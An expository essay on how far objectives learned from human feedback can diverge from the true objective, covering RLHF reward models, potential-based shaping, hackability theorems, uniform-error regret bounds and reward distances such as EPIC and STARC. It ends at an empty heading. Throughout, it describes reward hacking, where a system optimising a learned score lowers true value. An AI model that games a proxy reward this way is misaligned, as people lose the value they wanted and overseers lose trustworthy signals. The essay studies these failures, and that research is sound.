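# Formal bounds on the error left in objectives learned from people

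## What does it mean for a learned objective to be wrong?

Developers train many AI systems towards goals that no one has been able to express as a formula, such as a chat assistant being helpful and honest. They usually collect judgements from people, fit a scoring function to those judgements, and train the system to produce outputs that score well. The fitted function is the learned objective. It resembles what people want but doesn't match it exactly, and researchers, mostly in statistics and machine learning, have developed theory to work out how much worse the results are because of the mismatch.

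The best-known version of the procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then ask people to compare pairs of replies and use the answers to fit a reward model, which is a program that takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher numbers. For InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI reused for ChatGPT, Lambert gives about 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final optimisation, which are small quantities compared with the range of things users might ask.

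Besides comparisons, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists demonstrations, numerical ratings and written critiques as sources of learned objectives. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, describe learned scores in essay marking and speech-quality assessment. But pairwise choice is the standard case, and most of the theory starts with it.

### From choices to scores

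A single comparison carries very little information. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a real example. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the longer reply. The reason may have been the name, the caution or the length, but the recorded choice is the same in each case, so a reward model can't be trained to tell these reasons apart from this comparison alone.

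To turn many such choices into scores, developers generally use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every reply has a hidden score s, and that the chance of a person preferring reply a to reply b depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(b) − s(a)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead about 73%, and a three-point lead about 95%. Fitting the model means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Liu and colleagues explain that, in practice, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with a part that returns a single number, and train the whole model on the comparisons.

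Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, because only differences between scores enter the formula. Lee and colleagues note that even a shift that varies from prompt to prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. A learned score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and anyone who compares learned with true scores must first put them on a common scale. The model also assumes that people choose noisily around one underlying score, which is a strong assumption, especially when the choices come from many people.

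The optimisation step then trains the model to raise the fitted scores, usually with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Lambert writes the standard target as the expected score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it started with. The smaller β is, the further the model can move to raise its score.

### What the theorems compare

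The *true objective* scores outcomes or actions as the people concerned would want them scored. Nobody can look it up, but theorists assume it exists so that they have something to measure the learned objective against. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) describe a true reward function that might express the correctness of a proof or the helpfulness of a chat reply. The designer does not know this function and has to work with an imperfect reward model.

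Sometimes the objective used in training matches the intended one. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker, where passing the check is exactly what the mathematician wanted. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that many automatic checks in mathematics and coding reward only the final answer, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning earns full marks. It treats human feedback, feedback from AI judges and automatic checks all as proxies for an objective that training never optimizes directly.

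A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. The *reference policy* is the one a system starts from before optimising the learned objective, typically a pretrained model that has already learned to follow instructions.

The loss to people from a poor choice is called *regret*, and it equals the true value of the best available policy minus the true value of the chosen one. If the best reply to a question is worth 0.9 and the system picks one worth 0.7, its regret is 0.2. This calculation doesn't include the learned score, so regret may fall, stay the same or grow as the system raises that score.

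Regret also helps determine which differences between the two objectives matter. A learned objective that doubles every true score gets the numbers wrong but leads to the same choices. Wang and colleagues count a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true ordering of outputs. For questions about loss, it is more useful to define *misspecification* more narrowly, as any difference between the learned and true objectives that changes which behaviour scores best. Swapping the 500th and 501st best replies changes the ordering but causes no loss in a system that always picks the top reply.

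Choosing one reply is the simplest case. In a *sequential decision problem*, a system acts repeatedly, and each action affects the situation it faces next. Lambert's example is a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the thermostat receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. The physics of the room determines how the temperature changes after each action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. At γ = 0.99, the same stream adds up to 100. Lambert notes that RLHF on language models is usually a one-step problem with no discounting, because the prompt is the state, the whole reply is the action, and the episode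 ends there. Longer conversations and systems that act through tools are sequential problems.

### Wrong weights, wrong concept, too narrow a scope

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty objectives into three kinds, each of which can be illustrated with road traffic.

Suppose a city wants short commutes and wants drivers to accelerate gently, since hard acceleration raises emissions. Pan and colleagues use the term "misweighting" for an objective that includes both aims but gives too little weight to gentle acceleration.

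An objective can also measure the wrong concept. The city wants less congestion and tracks average speed instead of average journey time. Higher average speed usually means shorter journeys. But a controller that never lets a car merge from the slip road will raise the average speed, because the many cars already on the highway no longer slow down for it, while the passengers in the held car never finish their journey. Pan and colleagues call this ontological misspecification.

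Finally, the objective may cover too little. If monitoring every road costs too much, the city may measure speed only on highways, and a system that does well on that measure can push congestion onto local streets. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the same fault in other settings. A cow detector trained and tested on pictures of cows in grassy fields may rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand. A program can pass every test its author supplied and still fail on an input that no test covered.

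A single objective can have several of these faults at once, and the boundaries between them are not sharp. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua imagine two self-driving models scored on how well they predict human driving. One predicts slightly better where a person would steer in a wide lane but does worse when a hazard appears. Because wide lanes are common and such hazards are rare, that model may get the better average score even though it is far more dangerous. One could call this fault wrong weights or too narrow a scope. More data of the same kind and better training will not fix it because, as they point out, the failure can persist even when the system has learned its assigned target perfectly.

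Faulty objectives do not always do harm. Pan and colleagues built nine of them across four simulated environments, and four of the nine did not lower the true reward. In the traffic simulation, underweighting acceleration was harmless but underweighting lane changes was not, a difference that a designer could not have predicted from the labels.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adds to the list objectives that reward a step for its own sake when people valued it only for what it leads to. A person training a delivery robot may approve when it recharges, because a charged robot can deliver more parcels. An objective learned from this approval can reward recharging even when it doesn't lead to more deliveries. Wang and colleagues sort failures by what the system exploits: surface features such as length, shortcuts in reasoning, weaknesses of the judge, or the testing environment.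 These categories help diagnose failures, but Pan's describe the objective more directly, and a theorem has to start from the objective.

### How far off is it?

A theorem about loss needs a measure of how wrong the learned objective is, and two are natural. The *uniform error* is the largest gap between the learned and true objectives over all cases. The *average error* is the expected gap over a stated distribution of cases, usually the one the training data came from.

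A small average error is much easier to achieve than a small uniform error. Huang and colleagues use the average squared gap over replies that the reference policy produces, which developers can reduce by fitting the reward model to judgements of such replies. A small uniform error means that the error is small in every case, including those nobody has sampled, so no finite set of spot checks can establish it without further assumptions.

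"Average" error can also refer to different measures, such as the mean squared gap between scores or the share of pairs that the learned objective puts in the wrong order. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that a small error on one of these measures does not guarantee a small error on the other. Doubling every score keeps all pairs in order but can make the squared gap arbitrarily large. When many replies are almost equally good, tiny errors in their scores can put many pairs in the wrong order. A guarantee stated in one measure therefore does not carry over to a reward model that developers tested on the other.

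In a small example, a system must pick one of 1,000 replies. Their true values lie between 0 and 1, and the best is worth 0.9. The reference policy picks each reply with probability 1/1,000. The system does not see the true values and instead sees scores on the same scale from a scorer, which represents the learned objective.

Scorer A may be wrong about all 1,000 replies, but by at most 0.05 on each.

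Scorer B is exactly right on 999 replies. To the remaining one, whose true value is 0, it gives a score of 1.

Scorer A's uniform and average errors are both at most 0.05. Scorer B has a uniform error of 1, the worst possible on this scale, and an average error of 0.001. B is therefore at least twenty times worse than A in uniform error but may be fifty times better in average error. B would also do very well on a test of pairs, because 1,000 replies make 499,500 pairs and B can get at most 999 of them wrong, about 0.2%. A tester who checked 100 replies drawn at random would have a 90% chance of finding no fault. How much a system loses by trusting either scorer also depends on how it uses the scores.

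### The question

Few people who work on this expect the error to reach zero. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) splits a trained system's error into three parts, which arise because the model cannot represent the ideal function exactly, the data are finite, and training stops short of the best fit. In practice, none of these parts is zero. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a further gap, between the target and what people wanted from it. In some results, including those in *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025), some risk remains however many samples the learner collects, though these results rest on assumptions about how much information the feedback can carry.

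An unavoidable error can still be tolerable. Engineers can build bridges from steel whose strength they know only within a tolerance, because they know that tolerance and how a deviation in the steel affects the load the bridge will bear. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) sets a comparable condition for AI, requiring that the risk remaining after all safety measures be limited and justified, and that its assessment stay open to revision. Trying every available method is not enough to meet this condition, because showing that a risk is limited requires a specific limit. Can alignment be treated as optimisation that always leaves some error, and can that error be bounded?

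## Must the learned objective match human values exactly?

"Exactly" can mean several things, some much easier to achieve than others. A small example helps to tell them apart. A robot is always in one of two places, a warehouse or the corridor outside. At each step it either stays where it is or tries the door between them. People want it to pack orders, which it does whenever it stays in the warehouse, so the true objective gives 1 point for each such step and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a robot that starts in the warehouse and packs forever earns 10 points. One that starts in the corridor and goes straight in earns 9, because its first step earns nothing.

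### From identical numbers to the same best policy

The strictest demand is that the learned objective give the same number as the true one at every step. No one needs this, because doubling every reward or adding the same constant to each leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, as it does with scores for single replies. (The added constant is harmless only because this robot's work never ends. If the robot could choose when to finish, a bonus for every step would encourage it to drag the job out.)

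A less obvious change is also harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, attached a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s, and added the change in potential to the reward for each step:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action and s′ is the state it leads to. This is *potential-based shaping*. If the warehouse has a potential of 5 and the corridor has a potential of 0, a step of packing now earns 1 + 4.5 − 5 = 0.5 points, entering the warehouse earns 4.5, and leaving it costs 5. The robot can't profit by going in and out, even though entering earns nine times as much as a step of packing. The 5 points it loses on leaving come one step later, so the discount reduces them to 4.5, which cancels the 4.5 it earned by entering.

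The same cancellation happens on every path. When the robot arrives in a state, that state's potential is added to the sum, and at the next step it is subtracted with the same discount. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) derives that if γ is below 1, the potentials are bounded, and the process never ends, then shaping changes the total by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount and regret does not change.

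Bonuses without this structure can lead to badly wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the 1999 paper, cites an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. With a potential based on distance to the goal, the penalty for riding away on one half of each circle would have cancelled the reward from the other half.

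Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless one assumes more about the environment, any other change of this kind, apart from multiplying by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best. So a designer who wants a guarantee for every environment needs a learned objective that matches the true one up to scaling and shaping. Constant shifts are the special case of shaping in which every state has the same potential. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how these classes nest. The guarantee covers the values of policies, not how training proceeds. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that some learning methods, including those that use neural networks, may respond differently to shaped and unshaped rewards.

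A looser requirement, *exact value equivalence*, is that the learned objective rank all policies as the true one does. (In model-based reinforcement learning, "value equivalence" instead means that two models of an environment lead to the same updates of estimated values.) When the environment is fixed, changes other than scaling and shaping can also meet this requirement. Suppose the door opens on half of all attempts, and the learned objective adds 10 points when the robot gets in and subtracts 10 when the door stays shut. The average reward for trying the door is still zero, so every policy keeps its value.

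An even looser requirement is that the learned objective and human values agree only on the best policy. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which objectives meet this requirement. Each state must have some number Ψ(s) such that the expected value of the learned reward plus γΨ(s′) equals Ψ(s) for every action that is truly best and is less than Ψ(s) for every other action. The shortfall can be any size, so a disastrous action can rank above a slightly wasteful one under the learned objective.

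This loosest match is enough for zero regret if the system always finds the best policy and never leaves the environment it trained in, but neither condition is safe to assume.

### When the environment changes

Suppose the robot's learned objective is right except that it gives half a point for each step spent waiting in the corridor, perhaps because the raters liked the robot to keep out of the way. The mistake is harmless as long as the door always opens. Under the learned objective, waiting forever earns 5 points and going in to pack earns 9, so the learned and true objectives have the same best policy.

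Then the door starts to jam and opens on only one attempt in twenty. The robot loses so much time at the door that going in is now worth about 3.1 points under either objective. Waiting is still worth 5 under the learned objective and nothing under the true one. A robot that optimises the learned objective will therefore stand in the corridor forever, with a regret of about 3.1, although the objective has not changed.

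A difference due only to shaping could not have caused this, whatever happened to the door. For this reason, *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) treats objectives related by shaping as equivalent, even when a system moves to an environment with different dynamics.

Agreement on the whole ranking gives no such protection. The objective that adds 10 points for getting in and subtracts 10 for failing ranked every policy correctly when the door opened half the time. If someone repairs the door so that it always opens, the penalty never comes. Walking in and out forever, which has a true value of zero, is then worth about 53 points under the learned objective, against 19 for going in to pack. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a general version. It assumes that rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, and that the learner has determined them only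 up to changes that preserve their average. Wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, the learned objective's average rewards can then be anything. The target should therefore be stricter than a correct ranking in the training environment, though how closely human feedback can determine an objective is a separate problem.

### The case for an exact match

Real training doesn't jump to the best policy. It moves through a long series of policies, mostly towards higher scores, and stops somewhere. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, therefore asked when a rise in the learned score could ever go with a fall in true value. They call two objectives *hackable*, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

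J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the values of a policy under the two objectives. If the set contains no such pair, the objectives are *unhackable*. Ties are allowed, so one objective may treat two policies as equal while the other separates them. An unhackable learned objective would be reassuring because it requires no assumption about how the optimiser works or how far it gets.

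A pair of objectives is unhackable in two uninteresting cases. The objectives may be *equivalent*, meaning that they rank all the policies in the set identically, or one of them may be *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. The interesting possibility is a learned objective that simplifies human values without ever contradicting them, and is neither equivalent to them nor trivial.

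Learned objectives that differ from human values without conflicting with them seem easy to find. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and people value each clean room at 1 point. If the learned objective counts only the attic and the bedroom, no set of clean rooms scores higher than a set that people value more. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which people value at 2 points.

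But these comparisons cover only robots that make a definite choice about each room. Consider a robot that always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. Its true value is 1.5, but it scores 0.5 under the objective that counts the attic and the bedroom. A robot that cleans only the attic has a true value of 1 and scores 1. The two objectives rank these robots in opposite orders, so the simplification that seemed safe is hackable once the robot can act at random.

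Skalse and colleagues prove a theorem for settings with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. If a set of policies contains an open set, then any two objectives that are non-trivial and unhackable on it are equivalent on it. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy obtained by a sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. This is true of the set of all policies, the set of policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best, and the set of nearly deterministic policies. The result therefore still holds when only well-trained systems are considered.

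### Why almost any mismatch produces a conflict

The reason is geometric. Each policy can be represented as a point in space whose coordinates are its *visit counts*, which measure how often it takes each action in each state, on average and with later steps discounted. The policy's value is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so value is a linear function of position. Policies with the same value lie on a flat slice through the space, and value rises fastest at right angles to the slice.

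Each objective has a slice through any chosen policy in the open set. If the two slices differ, they cross and divide the surrounding space into four wedges. Both objectives rise in one wedge and fall in the opposite one, while in the other two, one rises and the other falls. Because the set is open, it contains policies in all four wedges, including some that one objective ranks above the chosen policy and the other ranks below it. The objectives avoid this conflict only if their slices coincide and both rise on the same side. Linearity then extends the agreement to every policy. The two objectives' values therefore differ only by scale and shift, so objectives that agree on every ranking also agree on how much better one policy is than another, apart from the choice of units.

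For the cleaning robot, value depends on three probabilities, one for each room. True value rises fastest when all three increase equally. The objective that ignores the kitchen rises fastest in a direction about 35 degrees from that one, so roughly a fifth of small random changes to the probabilities would raise one objective and lower the other. If the angle were 1 degree, the share would be 1 in 180, and it would be zero only if the angle were zero.

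When there are only finitely many policies, there are gaps between them, so an objective can change slightly without reversing its ranking of any pair. Skalse and colleagues use this to prove a more encouraging theorem about finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies. They gradually turn one objective into its opposite. Two policies must tie before they change places, and the objective at the first tie is unhackable with the original but not equivalent to it.

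*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates both theorems and corrects a gap in the one about finite sets. The original required only that at least two policies have different visit counts, while the corrected version requires that the visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a non-trivial objective must rank one above the other, so it either agrees with the true objective or contradicts it. Larger sets can still leave little room for simplification. In an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that any objective that ties three of them ties all four.

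A language model is closer to the open case, because it chooses its replies at random with probabilities that training adjusts smoothly. The theorem for open sets may not apply to it, because a network has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are possible replies, so the policies it can represent form a thin sheet within the space of all policies. But the local argument still applies to the network's adjustable numbers. If the directions that raise the two objectives fastest differ at some setting of those numbers, a small adjustment from there can raise one objective and lower the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* builds its proof on these directions and reaches the same conclusion about errors in a system's model of its environment.

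### How much harm does a conflict do?

The definition counts every conflict, however slight or unlikely. Of the two scorers of 1,000 replies described earlier, one is wrong by at most 0.05 on each reply, and the other is wrong only about a worthless reply, to which it gives the top score. Both are hackable, unless the first scorer's errors happen to amount to a change of scale. Shrinking those errors to a billionth of a point would not change this. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish a nearly correct scorer from one that would lead an optimiser to the worst reply.

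A learned objective can rank some policies wrongly and still have the right best policy. While the door works, the objective that gives half a point for waiting in the corridor is hackable, because it ranks waiting above a better policy. Waiting scores 5 but is truly worth 0, whereas going in and then packing or walking out again with equal chance is worth about 3.1 under both objectives. The best policy under the learned objective is still to go in and pack, so regret is zero. The wrong ranking does harm only if training stalls at a policy of waiting in the corridor.

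Unhackability also does not keep losses small. A constant objective is unhackable with respect to any other, but it gives a system no reason to do anything useful. In a less artificial example, a deterministic robot trained on the objective that ignores the kitchen can get the maximum score by cleaning only the other two rooms, and people then lose a third of the available value. Skalse and colleagues note that unhackability neither implies nor follows from a requirement that a policy's value be within ε of the best in every state, which is closely related to ε-alignment.

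The paper also calls its definition "arguably too strict", partly because it is symmetric. It counts policies that would be very good for people but score badly on the learned objective, and training is unlikely to find most of these. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes won't discover a solution to climate change. Simple policies of this kind are more worrying because they can appear early in training and lead developers to trust an objective that later goes wrong. The paper still concludes that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the claim that they are hackable, but it doesn't measure how large the conflicts are or how likely training is to reach them, so it doesn't show that optimising them is unsafe.

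Looser definitions allow objectives and models to be only approximately right. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* counts a conflict between a model and the real environment only if one policy is better than another by more than ε in the model and worse by more than ε in the environment. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities, measured by total variation distance. The paper proves that no such conflict exists if 1/(1 − γ) is less than √(ε/δ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, a model with δ of 0.0001 can't produce a conflict much larger than 0.01, on a scale where policy values run from 0 to 10.

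In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume that a perfect match is impossible in many domains, such as driving. They consider learned objectives that correlate with the true one on the behaviour of the reference policy, and define reward hacking as occurring only when optimising the learned objective leaves people worse off than the reference policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this less strict definition for one of its guarantees.

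In the warehouse, suppose the reference policy tries the door on half its steps in the corridor and packs once inside. When the door works, this policy has a true value of about 8.2 points, and optimising the learned objective raises that to 9, so there is no hacking. When the door is jammed, the policy's true value is about 1.8, and optimisation lowers it to zero, even though the learned and true rewards still have a correlation of about 0.8. Only the second case is hacking under Laidlaw's definition, but the learned objective is hackable in Skalse's sense in both.

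## If the error is small everywhere, how much is lost?

If a learned objective is close to the true one in every case, a system that optimises it can cost people only a little, however hard it searches. The proof takes three lines. Let R(a) be the true value of option a and R̂(a) its learned score, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. Let a* be the truly best option and â the option with the top learned score. Then:

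R(â) ≥ R̂(â) − ε, because the score overrates â by at most ε

R̂(â) ≥ R̂(a*), because â has the top score

R̂(a*) ≥ R(a*) − ε, because the score underrates a* by at most ε

Together these give R(â) ≥ R(a*) − 2ε, so regret is at most 2ε.

Scorer A is wrong by at most 0.05 on each of its 1,000 replies. The best reply is worth 0.90, and A may score it as low as 0.85. A reply worth 0.81 can score as high as 0.86 and be chosen instead, at a loss of 0.09. A reply worth less than 0.80 can't reach 0.85, so the loss never exceeds 0.10. The proof doesn't use the number of replies, so the limit would be the same for a million.

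The argument also works for any two options. If x scores at least as high as y, then the true value of x is at most 2ε below that of y. Scorer A is almost certainly hackable in the strict sense, but if training raises the score from A, the true value at the end is at most 0.10 lower than at the start, however many steps the training took.

The optimiser does not have to be perfect either. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that real training always falls short of its objective to some extent. If the chosen option scores within η of the highest score, the middle line of the proof weakens by η and the limit on the loss becomes 2ε + η. With η = 0.02, the limit for scorer A is 0.12.

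The proof only requires that the score neither underrate the best option by much nor overrate the winning option by much. Errors on other options can be large, as long as bad options still score too low to win. Suppose scorer A gave one worthless reply a score of 0.4. Its uniform error would rise to 0.4, but that reply still couldn't beat one that scores at least 0.85, so the loss would still be at most 0.10.

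### Errors that add up over time

In a sequential problem, a small error can recur at every step. If the learned reward is off by at most d each time, the discounted total for any policy is off by at most d + γd + γ²d + …, which equals d/(1 − γ). The three-line proof then applies to whole policies, so the loss is at most 2d/(1 − γ).

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound on how accurate the learned reward must be to keep the loss within a chosen limit. A policy is ε-value aligned if its true value from every state is within ε of the best achievable. Here ε is the loss people will tolerate, not the error in the objective. The paper's lemma is that if the learned reward is within ε(1 − γ)/2 of the true reward in every state, any policy that is optimal for the learned reward is ε-value aligned. In the worst case, the learned reward is too low by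 the full amount wherever the best policy goes and too high by the full amount wherever the chosen policy goes. The loss is smaller if the two policies share some states.

With γ = 0.99 and a reward error of 0.01, the loss is at most 2 points. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the total can reach 100, so the loss is at most 2% of the maximum. With γ = 0.9 and the same error, the loss is at most 0.2 points out of 10, which is also 2%. A longer horizon increases the maximum loss and the maximum total reward by the same factor.

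This doesn't help when the true reward comes only once. Suppose a robot has one parcel to deliver, for 1 point, and can earn nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.99, the learned objective gives 0.99 for the delivery and 0.01 for each step spent waiting beforehand, so it is never wrong by more than 0.01. Under this objective, delivering at once scores 0.99, while waiting forever scores 1 after discounting. The robot therefore never delivers the parcel, and people lose the whole point. The limit of 2 points still holds, but it is useless here because people could never lose more than 1.

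A uniform bound has a great advantage over a correct ranking because it still holds when the environment changes. The lemma covers every environment with the same true rewards and discount factor, whatever its physics. The warehouse robot that earned half a point for each step of waiting in the corridor had a reward error of 0.5. At γ = 0.9 the limit is then 10 points, the whole scale, so the lemma ruled out no possible loss when the door jammed. If the mistaken bonus is only 0.05, the limit falls to 1 point. Waiting forever is then worth 0.5 points under the learned objective, so the robot gives up on the door only if it jams so badly that going in is worth less than that, and people can lose at most 0.5 points.

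### A small chance of catastrophe

Regret is an average over what might happen, and people may care more about the chance of a disaster than about the average. In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) define alignment in terms of that chance. They assume an *alignment verifier*, a function that returns 1 if a sequence of world states is in line with human interests and 0 if it is catastrophic. An objective is *(ε, δ)-aligned* if every policy whose expected score is within ε of the maximum produces a catastrophic sequence with probability at most δ.

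In this definition, ε is the room left for imperfect optimisation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that the usual verbal statement of the alignment problem sets both ε and δ to zero, so that no policy with the top score may have any chance of catastrophe. Setting δ to zero makes the requirement stricter, and few technologies could meet it. But the requirement becomes weaker when ε is zero, because it then covers only perfect optimisers, and a real system that stops just short of the top score could do something disastrous without violating it.

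One of their examples is a fleet of self-driving cars whose reward counts accidents, smoothness and how close the cars keep to the legal speed. One day all the cars stop. When the passengers step out, the cars lock their doors and drive along the highway at exactly the legal speed, with nobody inside to disturb them. The score is close to perfect, but anyone watching would say something had gone wrong. In principle, the designer could easily fix this by subtracting an enormous penalty whenever the verifier returns 0, but people have only an intuitive idea of the verifier and can't write it as a program.

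A small uniform error can give a small δ if the true objective scores catastrophes low enough. Suppose ordinary outcomes are worth between 0 and 1, a catastrophe is worth −99, and the best policy averages 0.9. With a uniform error of 0.05, the policy with the top learned score has a true average of at least 0.8. A policy with catastrophe risk p can average at most 1 − 100p, so this policy's risk is at most 0.2%. But an error this small requires the learned objective to score catastrophes at about −99 too, including kinds that no rater has ever seen.

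Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think their own definition is still too strict. A fleet of self-driving cars that drives flawlessly might put professional drivers out of work and lead to social unrest, and under the definition this would be a failure of alignment. They therefore propose judging a system only by what happens in the simulator where it learns. This standard is much easier to meet, but it leaves out any harm that the simulator doesn't represent.

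### Distances that ignore harmless differences

The largest gap between two rewards can badly overstate how much they disagree. In the warehouse, shaping with a potential of 5 changes the reward for leaving by 5 points. The formula 2d/(1 − γ) then allows a loss of up to 100 points on a scale of 10, although the real loss is zero. Brown and colleagues rescale both rewards to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them. This removes differences of scale and constant shifts, but not other kinds of shaping.

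*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that also ignores shaping. EPIC first converts each reward to a standard form, adding and subtracting average rewards over randomly drawn states and actions so that any potential cancels out. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of transitions (a state, an action and the next state). The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation.

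For environments with finitely many states and actions, they prove that the regret from optimising the learned reward is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ is the typical (root-mean-square) size of the true reward on the chosen distribution. K measures how well that distribution covers what the system will do. It has to be large enough that, at any time step, neither objective's best policy is more than K times as likely to make a given transition as the distribution is to contain it.

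This bound guarantees a small loss only when D is very small. With K = 10, a typical reward of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 point out of 10 requires D to be below 0.00125, which means a correlation of about 0.999997. Even K = 10 is optimistic, because a system that optimises well may spend its time on transitions that are extremely rare in the data. If the distribution leaves out a transition that one of the best policies makes, no finite K exists and the bound guarantees nothing.

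*STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that track regret more closely. These distances also remove differences that average out under the environment's own transitions, then divide each reward by its size before comparing the two. If the learned objective ranks one policy at least as high as another, the paper proves that the true value lost by moving to it is at most a constant times the distance, times the gap in true value between the best and worst policies. It also proves that for some such pair of policies, the loss is at least a smaller constant times that distance and gap. A large STARC distance therefore means that a large loss is possible, whereas a large EPIC distance can occur even when it isn't.

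The faulty objective that added 10 points when the robot got through the door and subtracted 10 when it didn't shows the drawback of the extra precision. While the door opens half the time, this objective's STARC distance from the true one is zero. EPIC still registers a difference because it ignores the door's actual odds. That difference matters once someone repairs the door. The guarantee from a small STARC distance applies to only one environment, and the constants also depend on that environment.

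### Approximation or generalisation?

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue with Eli Tyre on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth argues that the 2ε bound is consistent with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The two can seem to conflict because the law suggests that optimising any imperfect measure ends badly. Wentworth says that Goodhart failures are about generalisation, not approximation, and come from measures that fit well in some region but are wildly wrong outside it. A reward model that is approximately right everywhere can be a little off without harm, he argues.

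Tyre objects with an example from his own life. At 20 he tried to maximise the number of pages he read per day, and he drifted towards lighter, faster books. He got little of what he had wanted from reading, even though light books are not unusual or outside what the measure covered.

The theorem supports only part of Wentworth's claim. A loss of more than 2ε proves that the measure is wrong by more than ε somewhere. Pages per day, for example, was badly wrong about light books, even if it tracked the value of reading well enough on Tyre's earlier mix. But the proof doesn't show that the large error lies in unfamiliar cases. Scorer B's one disastrous mistake concerns a reply that the reference policy produces as often as any other. "Large error somewhere" describes the problem more accurately than "poor generalisation", although unfamiliar cases are an obvious place to expect large errors.

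Tyre also suggests that some situations are too unlikely for errors about them to matter, but concedes that a very capable system would open up options nobody had thought of. He is more hopeful that a trillion examples of happy situations might determine every feature of happiness that people care about, even if the learned concept stayed fuzzy in other ways. Wentworth accepts that a system may well learn such a concept, but expects training on human ratings to make it pursue high ratings instead. He thinks ratings are "predictably spectacularly far off" from what people want in many situations. In one of his milder examples, queues might take up 95% of a theme park visit but only 30% of the memory of it. If he is right, an objective fitted perfectly to ratings could still have a large uniform error, and the 2ε bound would still hold but guarantee little.

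The same distinction matters for the idea that human values are fragile. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines this as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. If "slightly" means a small uniform error, the bound rules out a large loss. The claim can therefore hold only for value systems that are similar in a weaker sense, such as agreeing in most cases. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* examines how strict a guarantee of similarity between a human's and a system's values must be to rule out catastrophe.

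### Checking cases that nobody has sampled

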